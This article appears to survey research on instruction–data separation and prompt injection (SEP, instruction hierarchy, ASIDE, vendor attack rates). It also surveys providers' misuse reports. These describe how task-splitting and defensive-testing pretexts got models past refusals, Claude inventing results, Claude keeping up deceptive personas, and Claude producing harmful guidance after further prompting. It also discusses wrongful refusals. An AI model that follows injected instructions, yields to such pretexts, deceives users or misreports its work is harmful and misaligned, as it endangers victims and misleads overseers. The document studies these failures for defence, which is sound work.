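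### A definition and a score

Zverev and colleagues define separation by moving a short request, called a probe, from the instructions to the data. Let s be the task, d the text to work on, x the probe, and g(instructions, data) the probability distribution of the model's answers. The separation score is

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

where D measures how different two distributions are, and E is the average over many combinations of task, text and probe. In the example, s asks for a summary, d is the report and x is "answer in French". A model that separates well writes in French only when x is in the instructions, so the two distributions differ and the score is high. A model that writes in French both times scores close to zero. So does any system that simply joins its inputs without markers, because s followed by x + d is the same text as s + x followed by d.

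Nobody can calculate this score exactly, since a model has too many possible answers. The researchers therefore chose probes with a one-word answer that would hardly ever appear otherwise. In one case, the task is to judge whether a comment about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks for the name of a group of crows. If the word "murder" appears in the answer, the model has almost certainly obeyed the probe. The practical score is

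separation = (probes answered only when in the instructions) / (probes answered when in the instructions)

A second score, utility, is the share of all probes that the model answers when they are in the instructions, where it should answer them. The SEP test set has 9,160 items. GPT-4 answered about 7,630 of the probes when they were in the instructions, a utility of 83.3%. It also answered about 6,040 of those same probes when they were in the data, so its separation score was 20.8%.

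*SecOPD* (2026) notes that the word match can overcount failures, because the word may appear inside a longer one or the model may quote the probe without obeying it.

### Results for nine models

In the basic test, the system message held the task and the user message held the data, with no further explanation. The researchers then tried prompts that told the model which part to obey, and chose the best one for each model. They also trained the open models further to ignore probes in the data. These are some of the results, with the averages covering all seven open models:

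| Model | Separation, basic | Separation, best prompt | Separation, further training | Utility, basic | Utility, best prompt | Utility, further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 95.3% | – | 83.3% | 96.6% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 89.5% | – | 79.2% | 83.2% | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.8% | 49.8% | 98.4% | 86.0% | 74.0% | 51.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.3% | 62.6% | 93.3% | 83.3% | 59.7% | 16.5% |
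| Phi-3 mini | 13.3% | 30.8% | 97.0% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 69.2% |
| Gemma 2B | 73.2% | 92.4% | 95.0% | 36.7% | 15.3% | 30.1% |
| Average, open models | 37.5% | 52.6% | 95.5% | 67.8% | 62.3% | 50.0% |

The basic scores probably make the models look worse than they were. Developers train chat models to respond to what users write, so answering a question in the user message is reasonable unless something marks that message as data. The scores with the best prompt are a fairer measure, and for most open models they were still low. GPT-4 scored much higher, but it had helped to generate the test set, which may have given it an advantage. Even with a score of 95.3%, it obeyed more than 400 probes that its instructions had told it to treat as data.

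More capable models were not better at separating instructions from text. GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4 in the basic test, and Llama 2 scored higher than Llama 3. Zverev and colleagues suspect that weaker models leave the probe unanswered because they struggle to do two tasks at once. *The Curse of Helpfulness* also reports that robustness to distracting instructions falls as models grow (inverse scaling).

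After further training, Llama 2 had a separation score of 93.3% but low utility. It answered only 16.5% of the probes it was supposed to answer, and the separation score covers just those cases. The model may have learned to ignore second requests wherever they appear instead of learning to recognize where instructions come from.

### Training a priority order

Around the same time, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained a model to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above web pages and the output of other tools. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones. For example, a user may ask a car sales assistant to speak Spanish, but not to become a gardening assistant.

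To train the model on compatible instructions, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks and taught the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool output as one to ignore.

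Robustness rose by up to 63% compared with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had similar training without these examples. The improvement carried over to kinds of attack left out of the training, where robustness rose by up to 34%. However, the model also refused or ignored more harmless requests on two tests that used requests designed to look like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected that it would remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

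OpenAI has since added a rank for developers between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the resulting rule in terms of sets. Let Bᵢ₋₁ be the answers still allowed after the higher ranks, and Cᵢ the answers that satisfy the next rank's instructions. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one answer is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

If the system message requires a certain data format and the user asks for the word "kiwi", the model can do both. If a tool output then contains an instruction to write plain prose, no answer satisfies all three, and the model ignores the tool output's instruction. This rule settles conflicts, but that is not quite the same as separating instructions from data. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a report that contains a request to answer in French. The two requests are compatible, so a model following the rule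 literally would answer in French. Wallace and colleagues avoided this by having the model ignore all instructions in outside content.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning on simple tasks that a short program could grade, while another model kept writing new conflicting messages. Robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1% on average over 16 tests and from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections, but only from 88% to 91% on an outside test.

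Unlike a fixed set of attacks, people can adapt to the model's defences. Paid testers who could revise their messages as often as they liked succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one, despite making more attempts against the latter. When a second copy of the model checked the answers, they succeeded in 7.1%. These tasks were of the same types as those in training, so the results may overstate how well the method works.

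Some of the training tasks penalised needless refusals. Without these tasks, robustness was slightly higher (95.7%), but the score on tests of needless refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1% and helpfulness in sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A model can therefore score high on robustness while relying on the same kind of shortcut as Llama 2. The full training still made the model's answers slightly worse, as they beat those of the older o1 in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%.

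Other work extends the ranking of instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks and penalises violations of the highest ranks most. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) takes pairs of conflicting text-processing instructions and runs a program for each instruction to produce the right and wrong answers.

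All these methods depend on the model correctly identifying the source of each passage. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, probed models' hidden states and found that models classify the source of a passage more by how the passage sounds than by its role marker.

### Marking data inside the network

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) presents a theorem that training can improve a model's average behaviour but cannot guarantee separation in the worst case as long as instructions and data share the same embeddings. An obvious response is to give them different ones. Learning a second embedding for every token would double the size of that part of the network and require huge amounts of labelled text. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, instead rotate the existing embedding by 90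 degrees whenever a token belongs to the data. The rotation takes the numbers in pairs:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

Rotating an embedding of (3, 1) by 90 degrees gives (−1, 3), which has the same length. The application decides which text to rotate. An email program, for instance, would label the user's request as instructions and every message as data, and nothing written in a message could change its label.

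The researchers added the rotation to six base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained them on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples, none of them about attacks. The standard versions had the same training, with marker tokens around each part and a prompt that explained which was which. Both scores below come from SEP:

| Model | Separation, standard | Separation, rotated data | Utility, standard | Utility, rotated data |
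|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 81.0% | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 80.9% | 60.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 64.1% | 71.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 71.4% | 58.9% | 66.3% |

In these four models, separation improved without the loss of utility that further training had caused in the earlier study. The results for the other two are less convincing because their utility fell. Mistral 7B had the largest gain in separation, 44.1 points, but its utility dropped from 45.0% to 25.3%, and Llama 3.1 8B's dropped from 70.3% to 63.0%. Zverev and colleagues attribute Mistral's drop to a quirk of the utility measure, since the model did slightly better on another test of answer quality.

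Commands hidden in emails, web pages and tables succeeded 4.9% of the time on average, compared with 14.7% in the standard models. For commands hidden in code, the rate was 8.8%, compared with 15.3%. On a third test, the rate fell from 45.6% to 28.1%. The benefit was smaller when the malicious text came from the user, and one of the four tests of this kind showed no benefit.

Measurements inside Llama 3.1 8B suggest how the rotation works. In the rotated model, a probe could tell instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly at the first layer, while in the standard model the probe needed several layers to do so reliably. The researchers also found a direction that tracks whether text represents an instruction. In the standard model, 39% of the tokens in misplaced requests activated it, compared with 15% in the rotated model. When the researchers undid the rotation for those requests alone,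 the model obeyed them almost twice as often. This is good evidence that the fault comes partly from the shared embeddings and not only from the training examples.

The experiments used small models, one-turn conversations and existing attack collections, and did not include testers who adapt to the defence. The method also assumes that the application can identify which text is data. This is harder in a general chatbot, where a user may paste a document and a question into one message. Researchers are still looking for other ways to mark or filter text inside the network, such as the learned attention gates in *Heads of Security* (2026).

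### Why databases are easier to protect

Software engineers solved a similar problem in databases long ago. A website may insert whatever a visitor types into a database command. If that text contains commands in SQL, the database's language, the database may run them. This flaw is called SQL injection. Programmers prevent it with parameterised queries, in which they send the command with a blank in it and supply the visitor's text separately, so the database can never interpret that text as a command.

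David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that comparing the two is dangerous. Databases have a built-in distinction between commands and data, so a fix for SQL injection only has to enforce it. A language model predicts the next token from all the text before it and has no such built-in distinction, so training or markers can only add one on top. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that someone without its privileges can trick into misusing them.

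ASIDE weakens part of this argument, because outsiders cannot change the embedding rotation that labels text as data, just as they cannot change which text a parameterised query treats as data. But the database is built so that it cannot run that text, while the model has only learned to use the label and sometimes fails to do so.

Text could still mislead a model that separated it perfectly from instructions. Unlike a database, which can store a sentence without interpreting it, a model has to interpret a report to summarise it, so the report must affect the answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that false data can misdirect an agent that follows no outside instructions. If an email gives the wrong date for a meeting, an assistant that uses it to update the user's calendar will enter the wrong date, even though the email contains no command.

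David C therefore recommends limiting the damage from prompt injection as well as its likelihood. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to what that person would be allowed to do. An assistant would then have no access to sensitive tools while reading emails from strangers. Ordinary software, rather than the model, would enforce this limit. Marking outside text and logging failed actions also help, but David C warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether.

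### Whether the gap is closing

Developers now publish how often prompt injections succeed against their models, and the rates have fallen. They also depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted programming environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and within 200 attempts the rate reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, a rate of 17.8% would reach 78.6% after only about eight, since

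1 − (1 − 0.178)⁸ ≈ 0.79

The slower rise implies that the model resisted some attacks almost every time and fell for others easily.

Later models did better. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 scenarios in which it used a web browser. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic says another of its models, Mythos 5.1, is its most robust to date on an outside test of indirect injection.

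OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 separate malicious text written by the user from malicious text in outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a success rate of about 0.05% for direct attempts by a user against the largest version, Sol, in August 2026. Instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files or tool output succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol and 2.94% against Luna. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but the gap suggests that attacks hidden in outside content remain harder to stop. A 3.77% rate is high for an assistant that reads hundreds of messages from strangers, although it measures attacks in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a real breach.

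The gap is therefore closing for harmful commands, at least in the developers' own tests and Gray Swan's. It is less certain that models now separate instructions from data. A model can resist an attack by recognising that a command looks dangerous, and might still obey a harmless request in the text to answer in French. It can also pass by leaving out the suspicious passage, even when the user wanted the whole text translated. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) introduces a test that distinguishes between obeying such a passage, processing it as data and ignoring it. The user asked only for the passage to be processed, but a test that counts successful attacks gives a model the same credit for ignoring it.

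## Reports from deployed systems

AI companies investigate misuse of their own products and publish some of what they find. By October 2025, OpenAI had banned and described more than 40 networks of abusive accounts, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The users in such reports have real reasons to hide their purpose. They may work for weeks, use several accounts and change tactics when a request fails, and few experiments reproduce this behavior.

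Field reports usually lack a comparison group, so if a model helped someone who claimed to be a security researcher, readers seldom learn what it would have done without the claim. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a partial exception. A user asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised system, and Gemini declined on safety grounds. Google found that when the same user presented the task as a legitimate exercise, Gemini gave information that could help an attacker. The user kept using this pretext for several weeks. The new framing probably changed Gemini's response, but a single exchange cannot rule out chance, since models sometimes refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on another.

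The companies also publish only fragments of the conversations, so outsiders cannot judge what a careful reader would have noticed. The reports omit misuse that nobody caught, and a request that the model refuses outright seldom becomes a case worth publishing. The published operations therefore tend to be subtle enough to make some progress but conspicuous enough to get caught. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) acknowledges that its cases "aren't typical misuse". Google also has evidence from Mandiant, its incident-response business, whose investigations of break-ins contribute to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

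### An espionage campaign built from ordinary tasks

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into the networks of companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, and investigators confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

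The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude it was doing defensive testing. Their software split the operation into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. According to Anthropic, each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", and the instances did not have the wider malicious context. Security firms test their clients' networks with the same tools, so an instance that received one such task may have had as little evidence of malice as a model asked only how to open a locked car.

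This explanation fits only part of Anthropic's account. Claude also kept track of the operation over several days, documented every phase, and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. A company that hires security testers doesn't need its data sorted that way, so some instances may have had evidence of the real purpose and carried on. Anthropic did not publish the prompts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model missed this evidence or noticed it and complied.

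Anthropic eventually detected the operation because of its sustained activity. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any person could type them. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, and notified the affected organisations and the authorities.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse, suggests why the content of the requests was a weak signal. Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100. The espionage group scored 100, but it used only 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because its software linked the steps into one largely automatic operation. Across all accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the score (r = 0.27).

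Some kinds of request were more informative. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move between machines inside a network had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. But Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, designed the score themselves. They also included only banned accounts, so their figures can't be used to estimate how many legitimate security testers would look the same.

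### How far to trust the companies' accounts

Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign doesn't name the victims or include technical traces, such as server addresses, that other security teams could use to look for the same attackers. AI CERTs, a certification company, notes that some researchers urged caution because there was little independent validation. Anthropic based its estimate that Claude did 80–90% of the work on its reading of request volumes and timing, which nobody outside the company can check.

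Anthropic also found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that did not work, so the operators had to check what it told them. This qualifies the company's claim that the attack was largely autonomous. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in presenting its model as powerful, and the report recommends AI for cyber defence. Its admission that attackers used the product and that the safeguards failed for a while is more credible than the exact degree of autonomy it reports, because the admission is embarrassing.

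The September 2026 report gives outsiders more to check, including web domains and other traces for several cases. Some of its findings match earlier work by journalists. For instance, one surveillance product resembled one that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023. Some readers remained sceptical, and The National (2026) quoted a complaint on X that Anthropic makes claims that "cannot be verified".

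### Where the harmful purpose showed

Some users state their purpose. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a worker at a scam centre asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation. Another user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but it did edit the same user's status reports on such operations, and those reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

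Many other requests look innocent one at a time. OpenAI places tasks such as translating text, modifying code and building a website in a "gray zone", where context determines whether they are abusive. The company therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging isolated exchanges. One Russian-speaking malware developer was refused when asking directly for malicious code, but obtained components with legitimate uses and probably assembled them elsewhere.

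OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who asked for comments and comic strips about data centres raising electricity prices, which anyone might want. The same users uploaded work reports about influencing public opinion and avoiding detection by social media platforms, and these revealed what the comic strips were for.

Anthropic's September 2026 cases show how widely the location of the evidence varies:

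| Operation | Typical requests | Where the purpose showed |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda by Iranian state bodies | Campaign plans and manuals | In conversations where users named their institutions and roles |
| Weapons developers in Yemen | Flight-control software | Across sessions, which the users kept separate to hide their aim |
| Purchasing for Russian defence customers | Price enquiries and supplier searches | Across documents, including briefings about evading trade controls |
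| Deceptive dating apps | Playing a character in a chat | Mostly in how the apps worked and made money |
| Russian propaganda on Central African radio | News items | In an investigation that began with an outside tip |

The closest thing to a comparison between open and hidden intent is the case of an Iranian malware developer with accounts in 16 single-user organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into smaller tasks across later sessions, but Anthropic gives no refusal rate for those tasks, and they may also have differed from the open requests in other ways.

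The dating apps show that a long conversation does not necessarily help a model detect malicious intent. In two weeks, Claude produced about 2.36 million messages for at least 25,000 people, an average of at most about 94 each. Customers believed they were talking to real people, and the apps charged them to continue. Anthropic says the deception was not visible inside any exchange, because the instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app. But the instructions also included an order never to disclose that the model was automated, which was at least a warning sign. In a few sampled cases, the model mentioned the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

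Claude also failed when the evidence of harmful intent was visible. A user connected to Chinese state security asked for a report on suppressing unrest, a purpose explicit enough that Claude refused. After further prompting, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control".

Providers sometimes learn of an operation from outsiders rather than from their own data. Two of the nine influence operations in the September report were found through tips, one from people investigating the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, and the other from OpenAI. These cases show that a harmful purpose can appear in one message, across many messages or only outside the chat. The companies chose the cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate how common each situation is.

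### Checking who is asking

Providers now rely heavily on information other than the wording of a request. Investigators look for accounts that share infrastructure, signs of a disguised location, and the same work continuing under a new name. Google uses automatic classifiers and protections inside the model, and can also disable accounts. For some sensitive work, companies also ask users to prove who they are.

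OpenAI began a programme of this kind for computer security in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes it as a framework based on identity and trust. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported a shift from restricting what models do towards verifying who can use their most sensitive abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported that the expanded programme would cover thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Vetted users also got a model that refuses legitimate security work less often.

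OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to identical prompts at different levels of access. When a user requests a working demonstration of a published software flaw, which a defender might need to check a repair, the default service flags the request or offers safer help, while GPT-5.5 with vetted access writes the demonstration. GPT-5.5 with vetted access declines to run the demonstration against a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for specialised authorised work, does so.

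The wording is the same each time, so the answers differ because of the user's level of access, not because the model reads the text better. Vetting establishes who holds the account, makes misuse easier to trace and excludes people who cannot pass the checks, but it does not reveal intent either. OpenAI still blocks some activities for vetted users, such as stealing login details or attacking third parties' systems.

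Evidence about an account can also mislead. Anthropic describes an attacker who used stolen access keys for a month against European political organisations, so the activity blended in with that of the keys' owners. Other groups have tried to gain access to restricted models through vetted-access programmes. Trusted accounts are valuable to thieves, and since June 2026 OpenAI has required individuals who use its most permissive security models to have stronger login protection.

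Intent is even harder to judge in biology, because the same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon. In one case, Anthropic's classifier blocked a grant application for work that could make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The investigators were more concerned because the work was planned at a military research institute. In another case, Claude took about an hour to draft an entire application for research on how poxviruses evade the immune system. The proposal focused on weakening the virus, and the classifier did not block it.

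Anthropic concludes from such cases that in highly technical dual-use fields "it is not possible to reliably identify the intent of the user". It argues that the most advanced biological abilities should be available only through programmes for trusted users. The company also points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed their work was basic or defensive science. Knowing exactly what such a researcher intended would not have revealed the programme's purpose.

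Anthropic described work by biologists that could support the development of biological weapons, but it did not assert that they intended harm. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* stated that scientists had used the models "to develop biological weapons", which the reports do not show.

### What the controls cost legitimate users

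Stricter controls produce wrongful refusals, as tests with harmless but alarming prompts also found. A defender without vetted access may not be able to get the demonstration of the software flaw. The default service advises anyone who thinks the flag is wrong to "try rephrasing your request". The outcome then depends on finding acceptable wording, and an attacker receives the same advice. In biology, Anthropic restricts a wide range of dual-use questions on its recent models. Yet when it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, most of the roughly 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science.

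OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. At that ratio, blocking every conversation simply because it involves a scam message would stop three attempts to avoid fraud for every attempt to commit it.

Detecting malicious intent across messages also reduces privacy, because the provider has to keep conversations and sometimes examine them. Some business customers use services with zero data retention, where the provider does not store their conversations. The platform behind the chikungunya application used such a service to hide its content, and Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biology requires some data retention. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reports that OpenAI's security programme may also impose extra limits where the company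 cannot see the activity. A hospital or law firm with strict duties of confidentiality could therefore lose access to the most permissive tools.

Access is also unequal. The organisations that VPN Central lists as early participants include Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Individuals can apply, but a freelance researcher may find it harder than a bank with its own security department to prove that a task is authorised. Anthropic also banned two researchers who worked on toxins and venoms because they used Claude from countries it does not serve, a rule that applies whatever a user intends. The operator of the platform that served the chikungunya researchers regained access within days of a ban, and later set up the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models.
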